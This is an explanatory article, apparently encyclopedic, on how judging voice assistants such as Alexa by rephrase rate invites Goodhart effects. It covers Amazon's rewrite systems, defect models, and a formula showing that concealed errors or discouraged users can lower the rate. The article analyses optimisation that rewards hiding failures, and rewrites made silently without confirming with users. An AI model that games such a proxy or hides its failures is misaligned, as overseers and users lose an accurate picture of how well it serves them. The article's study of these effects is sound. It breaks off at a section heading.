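# Goodhart effects when a voice assistant is judged by how often users rephrase

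## Rephrasing as a sign that a voice assistant failed

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant are software that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song or setting an alarm. When an assistant gets a request wrong, many users try again, in the same words or different ones. This second attempt is called a *rephrase*. The *rephrase rate*, which some researchers call the reformulation rate, is the share of requests that users follow with a rephrase within a set time. People have little reason to repeat a request that has just succeeded, so developers treat a rephrase as a sign that the first attempt failed. Around 2019, Amazon began to mine rephrases for corrections and automatically replace troublesome requests with wording that had worked for other users. A replacement made by the system, rather than the user, is called a *rewrite*.

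Developers want to know whether people got what they asked for, and they use the rephrase rate as a measurable stand-in, or *proxy*. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistic becomes a less reliable guide once people start to optimise it. The rephrase rate falls when an assistant improves, but it also falls when frustrated users stop trying, and it can fall when a system silently swaps one request for another without giving people what they wanted. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the assistant handles a request, why people rephrase, and exactly what the company counts.

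### How a request goes wrong

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) uses the request "play maj and dragons" as its running example. The user wants the band Imagine Dragons. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe the chain of components that handles an Alexa request in *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*. Speech recognition first turns the audio into text, and in this case it wrongly transcribes "imagine dragons" as "maj and dragons". Language understanding then assigns the text a domain (music) and an intent (play something), and identifies "maj and dragons" as the artist's name. Entity resolution searches the catalogue for a matching item and finds none. Further components choose the application that should handle the request, compose a reply and speak it. All the components after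 speech recognition work as designed, but because the text they receive is wrong, the user hears that Alexa cannot find the artist.

Other requests fail after they have been transcribed correctly. Alexa transcribed "don't play this song again skip" correctly but could not interpret it, although it would have understood "thumbs down this song". In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for "Fearless" and gets the Pink Floyd song instead of the Taylor Swift one, a failure of entity resolution. Sometimes the user makes the mistake, as when someone who wanted "Beautiful" by Bazzi said "play bazzi angel". A component can also become more accurate and make the assistant's overall result worse. The correct reading of "play dancing on my own tiesto remix" separates the title from the artist, but if the music service that receives it needs the entire phrase as a title, the more accurate reading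 produces the wrong result.

### Why companies turned to users' behaviour

The traditional way to find such failures is to pay people to label logged requests. Liu and colleagues say a typical domain needs tens of thousands of labelled utterances, with separate teams of annotators for different components, languages and regions. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists at least three layers of labelling: whether the user was satisfied, which component erred, and what the correct interpretation would have been. The form of the right answer also varies by request, as Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants*, their work on Microsoft's Cortana. For "call James" it is a person, and for a reminder it is an event and a time.

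Annotators also have to guess what users meant. An annotator labeling "How is the weather in Olympia?" needs to know whether the speaker is in the United States or Greece, but privacy rules may prevent the annotator from seeing the speaker's location or hearing the recording.

Companies can ask users instead. Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, describe how Alexa followed some responses with "Did I answer your question?" Because the question is a nuisance, Amazon asked it at a sampling rate of only 0.01%. Alexa also could not ask users who had interrupted it or told it to stop, who were the most likely to be unhappy. Business figures such as monthly active users move too slowly to show within a short experiment whether a change helped.

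Logs already record user behaviour across all traffic. Park, Li and colleagues list the signals that developers can use: stopping the assistant, interrupting it, leaving a conversation unfinished, opening the next turn with "no" or "I said", voicing frustration, and rephrasing. The assistant's own responses also provide evidence, especially apologies such as "I don't know that one". Unlike signals such as "stop", which show only that something went wrong, a rephrase such as "play imagine dragons" also supplies the correction. Developers therefore used rephrases as data for automatic rewriting as well as a measure of failure.

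### When people rephrase

Studies of earlier assistants give mixed evidence on how well rephrasing indicates failure. Awadallah, Gurunath Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing and Predicting Voice Query Reformulation*, name two reasons users try again: the system did not recognise their words, or it recognised them but did not return what they wanted. Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, measured the causes in a commercial Japanese assistant. They drew 1,000 pairs of consecutive requests from its June 2016 logs, using only pairs in which the requests were at most 30 minutes apart and had similar but not identical wording. A developer who knew the assistant's components labelled each pair.

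Speech recognition had failed in 31.7% of the pairs, language understanding in 17.3% and reply generation in 5.1%. In 38.7%, the developer found no error. Some of these users were refining a search, while others had moved on to a related request, such as "Turn off Wi-Fi" after "Turn on Wi-Fi", which is not really a rephrase. This last share would differ with another assistant or filter, but it is large enough to show that two similarly worded requests within half an hour are weak evidence of failure.

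The same data suggest that counting rephrases misses some failures. Among the rephrases that Sano and colleagues traced to an error by the assistant, speech recognition was the cause in 57.2% of cases and an unsupported action in 1.4%. For comparison, they cite a 2017 article by Ruhi Sarikaya of Amazon, which gives figures of 12% and 14% for all errors in an assistant, whether or not they led to a rephrase. The comparison is rough because the two assistants differ. Still, Sano and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that people try again when they hear a garbled version of their words but tend to give up when they hear that the assistant cannot do something.

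The failures that lead to the most rephrasing may not be the ones that matter most to users. Jiang and colleagues had 60 interns at an IT company each carry out ten tasks with Cortana and rate the experience. On tasks such as making calls or setting alarms, satisfaction correlated at 0.77 with how well Cortana had understood the intent and at 0.54 with how well it had recognised the speech. A rephrase rate gives more weight to misheard words than to misunderstood intent.

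### Computing a rephrase rate

The rephrase rate is the number of requests that a user followed, within a chosen time, with another request that a detector classes as a rephrase, divided by the total number of requests. Both numbers depend on choices about what to count.

The first choice is the *session*, the period within which one request can count as a rephrase of another. Ponnusamy and colleagues split three months of Alexa logs wherever more than 45 seconds passed between utterances, a value they took from a separate internal analysis. The studies of Cortana and of the Japanese assistant used a 30-minute limit, a convention from research on web search. With the same detector, a longer limit can only increase the number of detected rephrases. Suppose the detector finds a match within 45 seconds for 60 requests out of 1,000, and within 30 minutes for 100. The rephrase rate is then 6%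 or 10% for the same assistant and users. The short limit misses people who rephrase later, while the long one counts more requests that are similar but not rephrases.

Amazon's 45-second limit also applies to the gap between consecutive utterances, not to the whole session. If someone says "play maj and dragons", tries "play pop music" 40 seconds later and says "play imagine dragons" 40 seconds after that, all three requests belong to one session. A rule that allowed 45 seconds from the original request would miss the rephrase, which came after 80 seconds.

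The second choice is how to detect a rephrase. Sano and colleagues used edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one request into the other, scaled for length. They dropped identical pairs, which score 0, and pairs that score above 0.5. "Play maj and dragons" and "play imagine dragons" score about 0.21, while "Turn on Wi-Fi" and "Turn off Wi-Fi" score 0.16, so by this measure the reversed command looks more like a rephrase than the actual rephrase does.

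Better detectors compare more than spelling. Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, compared both the wording of consecutive Alexa requests and the intents the system assigned to them. Jiang and colleagues added a code for pronunciation, which helps detect a repeated request when the assistant has transcribed "WhatsApp" as "what's up". Other teams trained classifiers on human-labelled pairs or compared sentences with neural networks. Park, Li and colleagues assume such a detector in their Alexa system but don't give its details.

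The "Fearless" example from Liu and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. The user says "play Fearless", "stop", "play Fearless", "stop" and finally "play Fearless by Taylor Swift". Assuming short gaps throughout, the rephrase rate is 67% (two of three requests) if "stop" does not count as a request and 40% (two of five) if it does. With the filter from the Japanese study, the rate is zero, because the first retry is identical and the second, at 0.52, falls just outside the limit.

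People also have trouble judging whether two requests serve the same goal. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), trained annotators marked the points in Alexa sessions where a user turned to a new goal. Their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With agreement this low, a rephrase detector has no firm ground truth for what counts as "the same request".

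### Rephrase rate, friction rate and human judgement

Discussions of assistant quality often confuse three measures. The first is the raw rephrase rate, which measures how often users rephrase their requests. The second is the *friction rate*, the share of turns (a turn is one request with its response) that a *defect model* marks as *defects*. A defect is a turn in which the assistant did not give the user what they wanted, whether or not anything in the log shows it. A defect model is a trained classifier that estimates from the log whether a defect occurred. Amazon's papers also call the friction rate the "defect rate". The third measure is a person's judgment of whether the request succeeded. The table shows how the three can differ for a single misheard request.

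| What follows "play imagine dragons", heard as "maj and dragons" | Raw rephrase rate | Friction rate | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa apologises and the user repeats the request | Rises | Rises, if the model picks up the apology or the retry | Failure |
| Alexa apologises and the user says nothing more | Unchanged by a rephrase | Rises, if the model picks up the apology | Failure |
| Alexa plays another band and the user lets it run | Unchanged by a rephrase | Probably no defect recorded | Failure, if the annotator can hear the recording |

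Human judgement comes closest to measuring what developers care about, but it is also imperfect. Annotators working for Bodigutla and colleagues listened to the audio and rated each response from 1 (the assistant failed to understand the goal) to 5 (it satisfied the goal completely). In a study with eight users and 30 set goals, the annotators' ratings correlated at 0.94 with one another but only 0.76 with the users' own ratings. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) describes a later annotation scheme that kept the rating of each turn and added questions about the whole conversation, since a user may reach the goal after several bad turns.

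Amazon's headline result for its rewriting system was a drop of more than 30% in the defect rate, which Ponnusamy and colleagues (2020) found by comparing users with and without rewrites for over two weeks. A model that detects friction identified the defects, so the result does not mean that people rephrased 30% less often or that annotators found 30% fewer failures. The model takes the user's utterance and Alexa's response as inputs. In an expanded version of the paper, *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents*, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2021) add that it also uses "other contextual signals". They built it by fine-tuning BERT, a general-purpose language model from 2018, on what they call a "rather limited" set of internally annotated data. They do not list the contextual signals or give the model's error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much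 a user's rephrase counts towards a defect.

Park, Yuan and colleagues give a fuller account of a different Amazon model, and their results suggest how much such a classifier can miss. Their network estimates the probability that the user was dissatisfied with a turn, using that turn and its neighbours, partly to detect rephrasing. They trained one version on half a million human annotations and another on 1.3 million data points from users' answers to the feedback question. The version trained on annotations alone found 47% of the dissatisfied turns in their test data. Combining both versions with the users' direct answers raised this to 60%, and about four in five of the turns that the combined system flagged were real cases of dissatisfaction. These figures are for a 2020 research system, not a current product.

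The measures also rely on some of the same evidence. Bodigutla and colleagues told annotators to consider later rephrases when rating a turn. The model they trained on those ratings also used the similarity of consecutive requests, which ranked among its ten most important groups of inputs. Rephrasing therefore affects the model through both its labels and its inputs. When a friction rate and a rephrase rate fall together, one drop is only partly independent confirmation of the other.

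### Dissatisfaction signals in language-model agents

Developers of newer systems, in which a large language model holds the conversation and calls other software, still look for the same behaviour. They use it to train models or to find faults in the material a model works from. The DRIFT framework (2025) fine-tunes models on users' expressions of dissatisfaction, which occur about twice as often as expressions of satisfaction, according to the summary in *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026). *TRACE*, written by three Amazon employees and published in August 2026, presents a system for finding faults. It searches an agent's past conversations for signs of dissatisfaction, traces each failure to an error or gap in the agent's instructions, documents or tool descriptions, and proposes a repair for a person to approve.

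TRACE sorts the signs into eight categories and gives each a weight:

- 1.0 for a correction by the user or a failed tool call;
- 0.8 for an attempt to repair a misunderstanding ("let me rephrase"), a request for clarification, or a repetition of the original request;
- 0.5 for negative sentiment, drift away from what the user first wanted, or abandonment of the session.

A language model assigns a confidence score to each sign. TRACE multiplies each score by the sign's weight, keeps the highest product, and sends the conversation for diagnosis if that product reaches 0.7 or if a tool has failed. A repetition therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.875 to trigger a diagnosis alone. Abandonment can never trigger one alone because its product cannot exceed 0.5, and adding frustration and drift does not help because TRACE takes the maximum, not the sum. However, the paper contradicts itself,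 as another appendix lists abandonment as an explicit signal with a weight of 1.0. The choice of weight determines whether TRACE examines conversations in which the user simply left.

The published test does not establish how well the categories work. The detector classified all 75 test conversations correctly, but so did a bare prompt that asked whether the user was dissatisfied. The conversations were synthetic, and all 60 failures contained signs of dissatisfaction, so the test could not show how many silent failures the detector would miss. Zhao and colleagues developed TRACE on a private business system and released none of its data, citing confidentiality. Their paper reports no rephrase or friction rate for Alexa+, Amazon's language-model assistant, or for its counterparts from Google and Apple.

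## How an assistant learns rewrites from its users

*Self-learning rewriting* means learning rewrites from logs of users' behaviour and deploying them with little or no human labelling. The system that Ponnusamy and colleagues built for Alexa pools what millions of people did after each request and looks for a different request that more often ended well. Nobody tells the system which sessions ended well, so it has to infer this from the log, and the rewrites it learns depend on how it does so.

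### Turning sessions into paths

The system starts from the 45-second sessions described above and removes any "stop" or "cancel" that comes before the end of a session. In the "Fearless" example, this leaves "play Fearless", "play Fearless" and "play Fearless by Taylor Swift".

The system then replaces each utterance with Alexa's *interpretation* of it: the domain, the intent and any named items. "Play Despicable Me" becomes "Music, PlayMusicIntent, AlbumName: despicable me". "Put on Despicable Me" can receive the same interpretation, so both wordings count as evidence about one request. Without this step, paths between exact wordings would rarely overlap, because people phrase requests in so many ways. Even with it, the system had about a million interpretations to handle.

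Each session is now a sequence of interpretations. The system adds a final step to every sequence, either success or failure, and then counts the moves between steps across all sessions. The probability of moving from interpretation *s* to interpretation *t* is the number of times *t* came directly after *s*, divided by the number of times *s* occurred.

The result is an *absorbing Markov chain*. In a Markov chain, the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state, and an absorbing chain has end states that it cannot leave. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects*, published in January 2020, compares the chain to the board game Snakes and Ladders, in which a player's chance of reaching a square depends on where they are, not on how they got there.

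Because the chain has no memory, it can join steps taken by different users. If some users go from a first request to a second, and others go from the second to a third, the chain contains a route from the first to the third that no single user took. This helps when all the users wanted the same thing. But if a few users give up on Imagine Dragons and ask for pop music, and others go from pop music to Taylor Swift, the chain also contains a route from Imagine Dragons to Taylor Swift.

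### Scoring a possible rewrite

Let *Q* be the matrix of moves between interpretations, so that its entry for *s* and *t* is the probability that *t* comes directly after *s*. Multiplying *Q* by itself gives the probabilities of getting from one interpretation to another in exactly two steps, *Q*³ gives them for three steps, and so on. Adding all the powers gives the *fundamental matrix*:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

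Here *I* is the identity matrix, which accounts for the starting point. The sum is finite because every session eventually ends. Each entry N(s, t) is the expected number of times that a session starting at *s* visits *t*. The system scores *t* as a replacement for *s* by multiplying this entry by the probability that a session at *t* ends in success at the next step:

score(s → t) = P(success | t) × N(s, t)

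A session can end only once, so this product is the probability that a session starting at *s* ends in success with *t* as its last request. The target *t* becomes a candidate if its score exceeds P(success | s), the probability that the original request succeeds without another attempt. The system then picks the interpretation with the highest score. If that is *s* itself, the system does not change the request.

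Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate the method with three sessions in which users want the album "Despicable Me". Call the correct interpretation D. According to Amazon Science, the other three interpretations, here called A, B and C, all contain the misheard title "stickable me". Interpretation A occurs four times across the three sessions, and each of its four possible next steps occurs once. The resulting probabilities are:

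| From | To A | To B | To C | To D | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No session goes directly from A to D. The probability of getting there in two steps, through B or C, is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. A user may first repeat request A one or more times, so the probability is 1/8 for three steps, 1/32 for four steps, and so on. Adding 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … gives N(A, D) = 2/3. Every session that reaches D succeeds, so the score of D is 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. Sessions never succeed directly from A, so leaving the request alone scores 0 and the system rewrites A to D. The score matches the data, in which two of the three sessions ended with the right album. Three sessions are enough only for a demonstration. The real system required a higher minimum number of customers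 and interactions, but the paper does not give the figures.

The score is the share of users who reached the target on their own, which is different from the share who would be satisfied if Alexa sent everyone there. Suppose a request succeeds directly for 30% of users, another 20% switch to a rephrase that always works, and the remaining 50% hear an error and leave. The rephrase scores 0.2 and the original request scores 0.3, so the system does not adopt the rephrase, even if it would have helped everyone who left. If half of those who left had tried the same rephrase, it would have scored 0.45 and the system would have adopted it. The method is therefore less likely to learn a useful rewrite when more users give up after an error.

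A rewrite has to be text, but Alexa may interpret the same words differently on different occasions, and people may word the same request differently. The system therefore multiplies each score by how often the original words received interpretation *s* and by the share of requests interpreted as *t* that used the proposed words. If Alexa always interprets some misheard request as A, and 70% of the requests it interprets as D have the wording "play despicable me", that wording scores 1 × 2/3 × 0.7, or about 0.47.

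The other step is to make the calculation feasible, since *Q* has a trillion entries when there are a million interpretations. About 97% of interpretations lead to an end state within roughly five steps, because people try only a few times before they succeed or leave. For each interpretation, the system therefore follows the paths out of it for up to five steps and solves a small matrix.

Ponnusamy and colleagues also trained a neural network on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrases. The network could propose a rewrite for any request, even ones it had never seen, but it could not detect when a request already worked. The Markov chain can detect this, provided its success labels are correct.

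### Success as the absence of failure

The system labels a session a failure if it ends with the user interrupting Alexa, for example by saying "stop", or if it ends after Alexa reports an error or cannot find what the user asked for. When the user interrupts, the system also drops that turn from the session. It labels every other session a success, which Ponnusamy and colleagues define as "the absence of failure".

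The rule handles the clear cases well. It marks a failure when Alexa answers "play a lever" with a song by The Mavis's and the user says "stop", and when a user leaves after hearing that Alexa cannot find "maj and dragons". It goes wrong when silence hides a failure, or when "stop" has an innocent cause:

| Session | Label | What the user got |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa plays the wrong album and the user leaves it on | Success | The wrong album |
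| Alexa cannot find "maj and dragons", so the user settles for "play pop music" | Success for "play pop music" | A substitute |
| Alexa plays the wrong song, and the user rephrases a minute later | Success, because the rephrase falls in a new session | The wrong song at first |
| Alexa gives the temperature, and the user says "stop" to skip the rest of the forecast | Failure | The answer |
| Alexa plays the right song, and the user stops it seconds later to take a phone call | Failure | The right song |

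A few false successes can prevent a useful rewrite. Suppose that Alexa answers request A with the wrong album instead of an error, and that three more users hear it and leave it playing. Interpretation A now has seven recorded next steps, of which three are successes. D's score falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while A's own score rises to 1/2, counting users who repeat the request and then accept the result. The system then treats A as successful and stops rewriting it, even though the only change is that more users put up with the mistake.

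Conversely, false failures can make a working request look broken. Suppose ten people ask for today's weather. Six say "stop" once they have heard the temperature, three go on to ask about tomorrow, and one says nothing more. All ten got what they wanted, but today's forecast gets a success probability of 0.1, while tomorrow's gets 0.3. Unless a later check prevents this, the rule would replace a question about today with one about tomorrow. Users do interrupt because they have heard enough. *SpokenUS* (2026), which describes a program that simulates people talking to a spoken assistant, lists this as one of three types of interruption, along with correcting an error and asking for clarification. The 45-second limit gives some protection, since a user who stops a song after several minutes is in a new session by then.

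It is hard to tell from Amazon's publications how often the rule errs, but there is some evidence that its signals point in the right direction. In the study in which Alexa asked "Did I answer your question?", Park, Yuan and colleagues had annotators review 7,447 requests. About 35% of the replies were neither yes nor no, most often because the user said nothing, and most of the silent cases were satisfactory. But the sample left out many types of request, as well as the users who had interrupted Alexa and were the most likely to be unhappy. If most requests in such a sample succeed anyway, most silent users will be satisfied even if silence is unrelated to satisfaction. The study does not report how many failures end in silence, which is the figure that matters for the labelling rule.

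Positive evidence of success would be safer, but it varies by application. Park, Yuan and colleagues give three examples: 30 seconds of playback for music, no change of destination within about 15 seconds for navigation, and no cancellation within about five minutes for a ticket booking. Their own model used none of these. Amazon Science describes a stricter test for Alexa than the technical papers do, in which a music session counts as a success if the song plays "for a substantial amount of time". The papers mention only unspecified edge cases, so the deployed rule may have been better than the published one. Playback time still cannot show whether someone has settled for a different song. Amazon Science acknowledges that the system may learn an invalid substitution when many customers fail to get one song and "bail out to the same chart-topping alternative".

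Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 article that these labels are coarser than their defect model's judgements. They used that model to filter the rewrites the chain proposed, not to label the sessions the chain learned from.

### From the chain to a lookup table

A daily job runs the Markov chain on recent logs, so Alexa does not have to run it while a user waits. The job stores the rewrites as pairs in a fast database, such as "play babe shark" with "play baby shark". When a request arrives, the system looks up the text from speech recognition. If it finds an entry, it passes the replacement to language understanding instead of the original, and the rest of the process is unchanged. If two days' data produce different rewrites for the same request, Alexa uses the newer one.

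A lookup is quick and can compensate for errors in speech recognition, errors in language understanding and users' own slips without changing the other components. The table matches only exact text, so an entry for "play the alphabet song" doesn't help with "do alphabet song". It also ignores context, including who is speaking, so everyone whose request produces the same text gets the same rewrite.

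The system also replaces the request without asking. Ponnusamy and colleagues reason that a confirmation question would add friction, which is true for users whose rewrite is correct. Other users could have said no to a question such as "Did you mean Imagine Dragons?" before Alexa acted. Without one, a user who receives something unexpected can only interrupt, try again or accept it, and has no reason to suspect that Alexa replaced the request. The designers relied on most rewrites being good, which annotators' judgements supported, and on a block list for the bad ones.

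By January 2020, according to Amazon Science, the system had been running for more than a year and was correcting millions of requests a week. Each correction also changed the logs used to build the next day's table. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with a model that distinguishes users' requests from the system's rewrites.

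### Correcting the interpretation instead of the words

Rewriting a request works around a faulty component without repairing it. In 2020, Park, Li and colleagues instead used rephrases to retrain Alexa's language understanding. Their framework adds two models to existing detectors of user dissatisfaction and rephrasing.

The *defect identification model* selects failures that language understanding could have avoided. Park, Li and colleagues trained it to predict defects using only the information available to the component they wanted to improve. If that information is enough to predict a failure, it may also be enough to prevent it. The filter partly worked. Annotators attributed 39.0% of the defects it selected to language understanding, compared with 14.3% of all detected defects.

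The *defect correction model* then chooses a better interpretation from the alternatives Alexa already considered. It learned from more than eight million pairs in which a defective request preceded a successful rephrase. The key assumption is that the interpretation of the successful rephrase is also right for the original request. This assumption fails when a user settles for a substitute and the detector treats the second request as a rephrase. Such users mislead the Markov chain in a similar way.

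Once trained, the two models produced more than 300,000 corrected labels with no human annotation. Annotators checked 1,000 of them and judged the new label better than Alexa's original choice in 399 cases and worse in 77. The rest were ties or impossible to judge. Park, Li and colleagues then used the labels to train a model that reorders Alexa's candidate interpretations. Unlike a lookup table, this model can handle new wordings and use context, such as whether the device has a screen. But it can also apply a pattern too widely. When a user who was trying out free content of a particular media type asked for "Wings of Fire", the retrained system switched to another type, probably because other people more often wanted that one.

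The results differ noticeably depending on how they were judged. Annotators compared 2,000 requests, 200 from each of ten domains, for which the old and new systems chose different interpretations. They preferred the new choice in 367 cases and the old one in 196, and called 1,412 a tie. In a live test on about 20 intents, the share of defects among requests that the systems treated differently fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. Both results may be right, since the samples differed and annotators judged interpretations rather than final responses. But the dissatisfaction detector that measured the drop in the live test also supplied the training labels. A system trained to avoid what a detector flags should score well on that detector, even where the detector is wrong.

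### Searching for a rewrite

Fan, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI*, kept the idea of replacing the user's words but dropped the need for an exact match. Their system, UFS-QR (User Feedback Search based Query Rewrite), treats each request as a search query over past requests.

Each document in the system's main index represents one interpretation and lists the wordings that led to it in the previous month, with how often each occurred and how often it appeared to fail. When a request arrives, two neural networks convert it into vectors and retrieve the documents with the closest vectors. A second stage ranks these candidates using around 250 further features, including their past defect counts. For a misheard question about the weather in "papa michigan", the first stage ranked Portage, Michigan, highest, while the second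 correctly ranked the town of Paw Paw first. The system replaces the request only if its confidence exceeds a threshold. Fan and colleagues set a high standard for precision because, like Ponnusamy and colleagues, they regard asking users to confirm a rewrite as friction.

A second index contains only the user's own successful requests. "Turn on cam" is a sensible command in many homes, but for someone with a device named "kim", the personal index can supply "turn on kim". "Turn on the moon light" works for a user with a lamp called "the moon", but another user may have meant to ask for the "Moonlight Sonata". If both indexes offer a rewrite, the personal one takes priority.

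UFS-QR still learns from rephrases. Its 40 million training pairs are consecutive requests, no more than 45 seconds apart, in which a defect model marked the first as a failure and the second as a success. The two requests also had to be close in spelling, or the second had to be among the alternative transcriptions that speech recognition produced for the first. These conditions exclude many pairs in which the user moved from a failed request to an unrelated one, which the Markov chain would count, but they do not exclude a switch to a different song with a similar title.

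Every entry in the lookup table comes from routes that several users' requests had followed, but UFS-QR, whose search reaches further, can produce a replacement that no user has ever made. Fan and colleagues report that its main index introduced 75% more previously unseen rewrites each week than the Markov system did. These rewrites have the least evidence behind them, since a check that compares past outcomes has no outcomes to compare until users have received them. In live trials, UFS-QR reduced the defect rate further, and adding the personal index also reduced rephrases by 4.33%.

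By 2022, Amazon had moved from retrieving rewrites to generating them. Amazon Science's *Data-efficient continual learning in Alexa* describes a language model that generates a rewrite word by word but can produce only requests that had worked for users before. The model still relies on the logs to determine which requests worked.

These systems all predate Alexa+. Amazon says Alexa+ routes each request to whichever language model suits the task, including its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. In an interview for *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, Daniel Rausch, who runs the Alexa business, says more than 70 models are behind the assistant. He does not mention rewriting, so it is unclear whether Amazon still uses the lookup table or its successors.

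## Why a lower rephrase rate need not mean fewer failures

A self-learning system keeps the rewrites after which users show fewer signs of trouble. A rewrite can lower the rephrase rate by reducing the number of failures or by reducing the fraction of failures that lead to a rephrase. The system will favour both changes, so its way of choosing would be safe only if that fraction stayed constant.

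### Goodhart's law and ordinary measurement error

In 1975 Charles Goodhart remarked, with monetary policy in mind, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that appears to reproduce his own account, explains that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each bank targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The post describes the law as a humorous aside, based on limited observation and no deeper theory. In 1997 Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form, that turning a measure into a target spoils it as a measure.

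*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term *Goodhart effect* for cases where optimisation itself causes the relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. Here, the damage comes from selecting changes to the assistant by their effect on the rephrase rate. Ordinary measurement error does less harm. A detector that misses one retry in ten understates the rephrase rate for the old and new systems alike, so a comparison still shows which system leads to more retries.

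*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the difference with a text generator that has three possible answers to a question. Two of them each appear 49% of the time and have a true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true quality of 0.4. Developers use a score that is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, on which the rare answer does very well. The three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

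Across the generator's normal output, score and quality correlate at about 0.88, so a developer who checked the score on a random sample would find it reliable. But a generator tuned to produce only the top-scoring answer would always give the worst one, and average quality would fall from 0.743 to 0.4. Similarly, a check on random traffic shows that when users rephrase, the assistant has usually failed, but it is much weaker evidence about rewrites that a system picked because users rarely rephrased after them.

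### The four terms in a rephrase rate

Suppose that a share *d* of requests end in a defect. A user notices a defect with probability *n*, and a user who has noticed one retries, within the time limit and in a form that the detector recognises, with probability *r*. Defects therefore lead to a rephrase in a share *d* × *n* × *r* of all requests. The other 1 − *d* requests got a good answer, but the detector will still count some of the follow-ups as rephrases, for example when a user refines a search or says "turn off Wi-Fi" after "turn on Wi-Fi". Call the rate at which this happens *f*. The rephrase rate *M* is the sum of the two parts:

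M = d n r + (1 − d) f

The same equation can be written as M = f + d(nr − f). If *n*, *r* and *f* stay fixed, removing one percentage point of defects lowers the rephrase rate by *nr* − *f* points. The rate falls with defects only if *nr* is greater than *f*. This is usually true, but it can fail when most defects are hard to notice and the detector produces many false positives. If users notice 30% of defects and retry after 30% of those, *nr* is 0.09. With an *f* of 0.10, fixing defects would raise the rephrase rate slightly.

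The more common problem is that *n* and *r* do not stay fixed. The table uses hypothetical numbers to compare a starting point with three changes to an assistant.

| | *d* | *n* | *r* | *f* | Rephrase rate | Defects per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 200 |
| Real fix | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 11.6% | 150 |
| Discouraged users | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 12.0% | 220 |
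| Concealed errors | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 11.4% | 220 |

The real fix removes a quarter of the defects. In the "discouraged users" case, the assistant fails more often than before, but users have learned that trying again is rarely worth it, so the rephrase rate falls by almost as much as it does after the fix. In the "concealed errors" case, the assistant also fails more often, but in ways that are harder to notice, such as playing a plausible wrong song instead of apologising. This case has the lowest rephrase rate of the three, so a team that chose between the changes by rephrase rate would release the one that hides errors.

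The formula assumes that users never rephrase after a defect they have not noticed. If they rephrased at the same 3% rate as satisfied users, the rephrase rate would be 11.7% with the errors concealed and 11.6% with the real fix. This reverses the order, but no experiment of ordinary size would detect the difference, even though concealing the errors leaves 70 more defects per 1,000 requests than the real fix does.

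A developer cannot tell from *M* alone which case applies, because *M* is one number that depends on four unknowns. Solving the formula for the defect share gives d = (M − f)/(nr − f). With *f* at 3%, a rephrase rate of 11.55% implies a defect share of 15% if *nr* is 0.60, 21% if it is 0.44 and 32% if it is 0.30. More data would give a more precise estimate of *M* but would not narrow this range. Even a developer who knew *d* and *f* could calculate only the product *nr*, and so could not tell whether users were missing more defects or had stopped retrying.

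Random assignment does not solve this either. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new system, so the two groups are alike at the start and the test gives a valid estimate of how a change affects the rephrase rate. But if the new system makes errors harder to notice, the change itself makes *n* differ between the groups, and the estimate of its effect on *M* is not a valid estimate of its effect on *d*.

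The remaining term, *f*, is small, but changes in it strongly affect the rephrase rate because it applies to successful requests, which are the large majority. At the baseline, a one-point rise in *f* adds 0.8 points to the rate, while a one-point rise in defects adds 0.57. If *f* rose from 3% to about 6.4%, perhaps because people explore more once an assistant works better, the rate would stay at 14.4% and hide the real fix.

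Whether a correction counts toward *f* or *dnr* depends on whether we judge single turns or whole conversations. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* gives an invented example in which a user asks for the Giants' score and hears about the New York football team. The user says they meant the San Francisco baseball team, and the assistant gives the last result and the time of the next game. If we judge each turn separately, the first answer was a defect and the correction belongs to *dnr*. But the conversation as a whole is a good one, of the kind people have with each other all the time, so judging it as a whole puts the correction in *f*.

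### Which kinds of Goodhart effect apply

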